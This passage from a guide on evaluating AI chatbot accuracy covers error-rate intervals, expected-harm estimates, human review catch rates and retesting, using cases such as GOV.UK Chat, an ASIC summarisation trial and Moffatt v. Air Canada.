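| Fabrication | 2 | 0.3% | 0.1–1.2% | 0 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0–0.9% | 0 |
| All | 18 | 3.0% | 1.9–4.7% | 5 |

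The intervals for omissions and distortions overlap heavily, so the table is weak evidence that omissions are more common. The five most serious errors amount to 0.8% of answers, with an interval of 0.4% to 1.9%. There were only two fabrications, so the zeros in the last column don't show that fabrications are harmless.

Guidance on what to publish with such a table is fairly consistent. Khoruzhaya and colleagues ask for 95% intervals, a justification of the sample size and at least two independent experts. If a study uses a model judge, they also ask for the judge's version, prompts and agreement with people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls for checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Its guide builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST opened for comment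 in early 2026.

Severity also depends on how many people receive the same wrong answer. On the harm scale that Asgari and colleagues adapted from medical-device safety, a severe injury with quick recovery ranks one level higher if it affects several patients instead of one. A chatbot can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks, while a mistaken employee misleads only the customers they serve. The insurer should record how often customers ask each failed question and how badly a wrong answer could harm them.

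## Deciding whether the error rate is low enough

The insurer's audit found a material error in 18 of 600 answers, or 3.0%, and 5 of those errors could cause a customer to lose the claim. To decide whether to launch, the firm has to estimate how many customers would get such answers, what they would lose, and how they would fare without the chatbot.

### From a rate to expected harm

The firm should define severity classes before anyone sees the results. Williams and colleagues scored errors in emergency notes on an eight-level scale that ended in death, but an insurer could manage with three classes:

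- A severe error could cost the customer the claim.
- A moderate error could cost the customer a smaller sum, or time.
- A minor error changes nothing the customer does, owes or is owed.

Only severe and moderate errors are material, so the 18 errors divide into 5 severe and 13 moderate. The expected harm over a year is

$$H = N\sum_{s} r_s\,a_s\,c_s$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $r_s$ is the share with an error of class $s$, $a_s$ is the chance that the customer acts on the error and loses by it, and $c_s$ is the average loss. Suppose the insurer expects 50,000 questions a year. The chances and losses below are illustrative.

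| Class | Error rate | Wrong answers a year | Chance of a loss | Average loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.83% | 417 | 5% | £4,000 | £83,000 |
| Moderate | 2.17% | 1,083 | 10% | £50 | £5,000 |

Severe errors are 28% of the material errors but cause 94% of the expected harm. Halving the moderate errors would save customers less than £3,000 a year, while preventing one severe error in ten would save them about £8,000.

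These totals are rough. The 95% interval for the severe rate runs from 0.4% to 1.9%, which puts the harm from severe errors between about £36,000 and £194,000. The chance of a loss is usually a guess until the firm has followed up some real customers. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting next year's losses.

It also treats one customer who loses £4,000 as equivalent to 80 who lose £50 each. Most firms would not want to accept a ruined claim just because the chatbot saved thousands of other people a phone call, so they need a separate limit for severe errors.

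Suppose the insurer sets that limit at 1% of answers. The measured rate of 0.8% is below it, but the upper end of the interval is nearly twice the limit. If the firm requires the whole interval to lie below 1%, an audit of 600 answers can pass with at most one severe error. The firm should decide before the audit whether the measured rate or the whole interval must be below the limit, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the test that allows a launch.

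Some limits are so low that no affordable audit could confirm the chatbot meets them, and the firm then has to change the design. About 2,000 of the 50,000 questions would concern written notices of suspected fraud, and at the measured error rate of 7.6% the chatbot would get about 150 of them wrong. The firm could send these questions to staff, but a policyholder who has received a notice may ask only "How long does my insurer have?", and the software would not flag the question. Showing the exact text of 7.1 and 7.2 below every answer about the deadline would also help that policyholder, if they read it.

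### Staff and search as a baseline

A 3% error rate is an improvement if the firm's call-centre staff get 6% of the same questions wrong, but worse than using staff if they get only 1% wrong. To measure the staff's error rate, the firm can have them answer a sample of the test questions under normal working conditions. The experts who label the chatbot's answers then label the staff's answers too, without knowing which are which. Staff should be free to ask the caller questions, as they would on the phone, since much of their advantage over the chatbot may come from asking whether the insurer has sent a notice.

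The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, ran an early test of this kind. According to interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*, the trial lasted from 15 January to 16 February 2024. Amazon Web Services used Meta's Llama2-70B model to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Five ASIC employees scored these summaries and human-written ones without being told that a model had written any of them.

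Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 and the model's scored 35. The model did worse on every criterion. The assessors found fabrications as well as omissions. In one case, the human summary stated that the submission did not mention ASIC, while the model added analysis that was not in the document. ASIC shelved the tool immediately afterwards, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*.

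The scores don't show how well current models would perform. The testers spent only a week improving the model's set-up, and the trial report, quoted in Riotact (2024), limits the findings to one model at one point in time. The scores also measure overall quality, not how often the model made errors. The blind comparison is worth copying, though three of the five assessors later said they had suspected an AI trial. A firm can reduce such suspicion by putting all the answers in the same format.

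Search is a harder baseline to measure. It may fail to find the right page, but a customer who opens that page can read the rule with its exceptions. The firm would have to give some people the search tool and others the chatbot, then compare how many reach the right conclusion.

Customers may also use a public AI tool instead. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, repeats an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Someone asks Google what it costs to set up a charity, and an AI summary gives £40 by post or £13 online. The department's correct figures, which are the fees for incorporating a company, had been £124 by post and £100 online since 1 February 2026. A chatbot that draws on the official fees page would easily improve on that summary, but might not improve on the page itself.

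### What the rules require

None of the rules and guidance below sets a maximum error rate.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating accuracy directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, which is the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name, is responsible for meeting this requirement. It must also state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. An organisation that only uses the system has other duties, such as following those instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

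The EU AI Act lists specific high-risk uses, including setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance and assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Explaining a regulated product does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk. A chatbot that only explains a claims deadline would probably not be covered, but a tool that helps decide who gets a benefit could be. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a firm should check which date now applies to its system.

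In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance for American banks on model risk, the risk of relying on a faulty model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, it sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

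Chatbots are still supervised. According to *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the supplier Roval AI, regulators tell banks in a footnote to the guidance to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools outside its scope. The regulators also planned to ask banks for information about their use of generative AI. In June, The Financial Express reported in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) that supervisors were already looking more closely at AI use.

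The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, it reminded them that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 2210, on communications with the public, forbids omitting a material fact or qualification if this would make the communication misleading. A checker that ignores omissions would therefore miss this kind of breach.

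British financial rules also apply regardless of the technology a firm uses. Insurers must take reasonable steps to communicate in a way that is clear, fair and not misleading. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to support customers' understanding and, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 adds expectations for validating and monitoring models at the larger banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital.

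The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, added sections on AI to its supervision guidance in June 2026 (Local Government Lawyer, *Solicitors Regulation Authority highlights concern over AI-generated inaccuracies and breaches of confidentiality*). Firms may use AI to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work (Legal Futures, *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*). The SRA stressed that the revised guidance created no new standards (Solicitor News, *SRA updates supervision guidance following Mazur ruling*).

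The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) followed on 17 August. Under the notice, solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. They should be satisfied that every case they cite in court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances their argument. Checking that a case exists would meet only part of this duty. The SRA sets the standard and leaves firms to decide how to meet it.

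Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" leave the firm to choose an error limit and defend it. A written decision that gives the measured rate, the expected harm and the alternatives would be much easier to defend than a supplier's claim that its product is "over 95% accurate".

### Who answers for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

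The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. A firm therefore can't assume that linking to the correct rule will protect it from liability for a wrong answer. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and a prominent warning might have changed the result.

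Warnings did help OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court's reasons included ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the statement had not believed it. The case concerned a general-purpose chatbot and a person's reputation, so it offers little support to an insurer whose chatbot misstates its policy terms to a customer who believes the answer.

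The English rulings that the SRA cites concern lawyers who passed on false material generated by a model. *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) involved false citations in documents before the High Court. The solicitor and the barrister faced a wasted costs application and were referred to their regulators. In *BCP v A Mother* (2026), the Family Court found that an unregistered barrister had unintentionally misled it with invented material. The High Court repeated in *Cork v Smith* (2026) that authorised persons are responsible for unchecked hallucinations. These cases do not settle what a firm owes a member of the public who relies on its chatbot, but they give professionals no reason to think that blaming the software will excuse them.

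### GOV.UK Chat, from pilot to launch

The British government's decision about whether to launch its chatbot is well documented. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how the Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases. The first three took place inside government and included an exercise in which colleagues tried to break the system. A dozen users then tried it, and the team invited 1,000 more to a private pilot. The chatbot used OpenAI's gpt3.5-turbo-16k and handled content a whole page at a time, and some pages were too long for it to answer from.

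Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful, but experts who assessed a sample were less satisfied. Overall accuracy fell short of the standard required for a site like GOV.UK, and the team saw a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A firm with a trusted brand should expect the same from its users, and should not treat their satisfaction as evidence of accuracy.

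The Government Digital Service then judged each new version by six criteria:

- groundedness: the response strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content
- relevance and answer rate: it addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy: every fact matches a GOV.UK source
- factual completeness: it includes all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
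- reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content

Each change was meant to improve at least one criterion without worsening the others. Scoring completeness separately was a good choice because a system can easily become better grounded by leaving out information.

Two public pilots followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope.

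The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and better models for the rise in accuracy from 76% to 90%. Its announcement doesn't include the model or date for the 76% figure, so readers can't tell from the rise how much the move from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's contributed.

The 90% figure is harder to interpret because of how partly correct answers are marked. When GOV.UK doesn't contain a complete answer, the chatbot is designed to give a partial one and point to the most relevant guidance. The strict marking standard can count such an answer as a failure. Some of the remaining 10% may therefore be harmless gaps that the chatbot acknowledged, and some may be exceptions that it left out without warning, but the published figure doesn't separate them.

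The chatbot also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to the questions it answers, then out of 100 questions within its scope, it would answer about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leave 12 unanswered.

The chatbot became available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the next seven weeks. Its performance matched the pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), and the official launch followed on 14 May. The app then had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

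That month the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on tax for people with low incomes, ran its own test. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three answers:

- A user with £5,000 of bank interest asked whether a tax return was necessary. The chatbot correctly explained that savings income has to exceed £10,000 before it requires one, and added that other factors might.
- Asked whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, it answered that no tax would arise. In fact, tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.
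- Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked about repaying a winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with "No" and only later advised checking total income against the £35,000 threshold.

The capital gains answer is clearly wrong and could lead to an unexpected tax bill. The winter fuel answer is harder to classify, because it includes the condition that makes it correct. But £2,000 of other taxable income would take this person to the threshold, and a reader who stopped at "No" would not know to check. An auditor should treat an answer like this as wrong if a typical user would act on the first line.

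LITRG found tax answers less accurate than the official figure of 90%, but it gives no count and acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. Its test is therefore good evidence that serious errors occur but weak evidence of how often. The choice of sources may be one cause of the errors. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot does not use the tax authority's technical manuals, which cover many cases that the general guidance omits.

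### Whether 90% justified the launch

The first argument for launching is that GOV.UK Chat scored 90% under a strict marking standard, which means more than the same score under a looser one. People were also already asking other AI tools, and the Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. The chatbot gives information and makes no decisions about anyone's case. It links to its sources, and people can still phone government helplines, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026). Launching quietly let the team check that real use matched the pilots before advertising the service.

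The case against is that many users would get inaccurate answers, and the average error rate doesn't show where the errors fall or how serious they are. If each registered user asked two questions a year, the same rates would produce about 99,000 inaccurate answers. Tax was among the most popular topics after the quiet launch, and LITRG found serious errors in the answers about tax. The error rate under the strict standard isn't broken down by severity, so nobody outside the team can tell whether 1% or 8% of answers would lead someone to lose money.

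The comparison with search is incomplete as well. The October 2025 transparency record from DSIT, the science and technology ministry that includes the Government Digital Service, describes the chatbot as faster and easier to use than browsing and "comparable" to GOV.UK's own search. That is a claim about convenience, and it doesn't show that people who use the chatbot reach the right answer more often than people who search. A user who misses an exception on the official page also had a chance to read it, whereas a chatbot's answer could leave it out.

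On this evidence, it was reasonable to launch the chatbot quietly in an optional app feature, because this limited the number of people affected while the team collected real questions. The 90% alone does not justify extending the chatbot to the whole website, which the team planned to start testing later in 2026. To make that decision, the team needs severe-error rates for each major topic and a comparison with search on the same questions. If capital gains questions have a high rate of severe errors, the chatbot could link to the guidance on that topic instead of answering, while still answering questions about apprenticeships.

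### Whether human review catches the rest

A common reply to a high error rate is that a person will check the answer. The benefit depends on how many answers people check and how many of the errors they find. If the chatbot's error rate is $r$, people review a share $c$ of its answers at random, and reviewers catch a share $k$ of the errors they see, the rate that remains is

$$r\,(1 - ck)$$

If the error rate is 3%, reviewers who read every answer and catch 80% of errors would lower it to 0.6%. If they read only a tenth of the answers, the rate would fall to 2.8%.

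The share of answers that reviewers check can drop sharply between a pilot and ordinary use. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a tool that uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the cases, and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, as a minister explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Even after this filtering, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

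All asylum caseworkers were given the tool in April 2026. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found a higher error rate in those samples than in the pilot. If 9% of summaries were still faulty, there would be 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000, and specialists would check only 3 of the 1,000. Caseworkers would have to do nearly all the checking, though they use the tool to spend less time on the transcript.

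Open Rights Group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, but its figures come from ministers' replies and freedom of information requests. The higher error rate may be partly due to which summaries the specialists chose to sample, but the fall in coverage is harder to dismiss.

Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors than many firms assume. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers were correct only about 45% of the time when the rating was wrong. A reviewer who checks a sentence against the rule itself has better evidence than a radiologist with a blurred image, but the experiment shows how strongly a suggested answer can influence an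 expert.

Careful checking also takes time. The Australian assessors thought the model's summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check the facts. A reviewer who reads only the chatbot's answer won't catch a missing exception, and the chatbot saves little time if the reviewer has to read the whole rule to find it.

The person reviewing a public chatbot's answers is often the customer. Under "Human review", the DSIT record describes how users are shown the source pages and encouraged to check them. The 2023 pilot had already found that some users underestimate the risk of error, and a person without legal or tax training would find it hard to notice what an answer omits.

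A firm that relies on review should measure how many errors its reviewers catch, as it would for any other checker. It can do this by planting errors in the reviewers' normal queue, as long as it removes the affected answers before they reach customers. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the firm should use a catch rate of 60% in the formula, with a confidence interval because the sample is small, and plan for a lower rate when reviewers are busy.

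### What to record

The record should let someone outside the project reconstruct the decision. It needs at least:

- the exact versions of the model, prompt, search software and source documents
- the test questions, answers, expert labels and required passages
- the severity definitions and limits, with the date on which the firm set them
- the error rates by topic and severity, with their intervals
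- the results for staff, search or any other alternative
- the measured performance of model judges and human reviewers
- the name of the person who approved the launch, and their reasons

The date the limit was set matters because meeting a limit chosen after the results are known is little evidence that the error rate is low enough. The reasons for the decision matter most when the firm accepts a known weakness. If the insurer launches despite a 7.6% error rate on fraud notices, it should record how the affected customers are protected.

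Once the chatbot is live, the firm also needs to keep the chatbot's answers and a record of which passages it used, because a customer may complain long after the model or the rule has changed. GOV.UK Chat stores questions and answers for 12 months, and LITRG advises taxpayers to take screenshots. An insurer should probably keep answers for as long as customers can bring a claim over them, subject to data protection law.

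### When to test again

An audit applies to the system that the firm tested. Different changes call for different amounts of retesting:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same model | All the questions, including the altered-source and closed-book tests |
| New prompt, document splitting or search | All the questions |
| Amended rule or guidance | Every question that depends on the changed text |
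| New judge model or judge prompt | The judge, on labelled answers and planted errors |
| New group of users, language or channel | A fresh sample of their questions |
| No known change | A regular random sample of live answers |

A new model needs the full test even if it is better in general, because some newer models have reproduced documents less faithfully than their predecessors. The firm should keep the chatbot on one model version where it can, and its contract should require notice before the supplier changes or withdraws that version. Otherwise the supplier could change the model without warning, and the audit would describe a version the chatbot no longer uses.

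A sentence added to the prompt to fix one failed answer can affect every other answer, so rerunning only the failed question is not enough. For this reason, the Government Digital Service avoids fixes aimed at particular questions and measures the effect of each change. Developers can reuse old questions for quick checks, but the firm needs to measure the new error rate on unseen questions before relying on it.

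Documents change too often for a full test each time. GOV.UK Chat's search index, for example, updates whenever the government publishes or amends a page. A firm can retest only the affected questions if it links each test question to the passages its answer must include. When the regulator amends 7.2, software lists the affected questions, an expert updates the correct answers, and the chatbot answers those questions again. A new definition of "proof of loss" would affect every question about the deadline, including those on 7.1, even if 7.1 itself did not change.

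The firm should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the chatbot, and who can do so without waiting for a committee. The insurer could suspend answers on a topic after one confirmed case of a customer losing a valid claim, and resume them only after staff have found the cause and contacted everyone who received the same answer.
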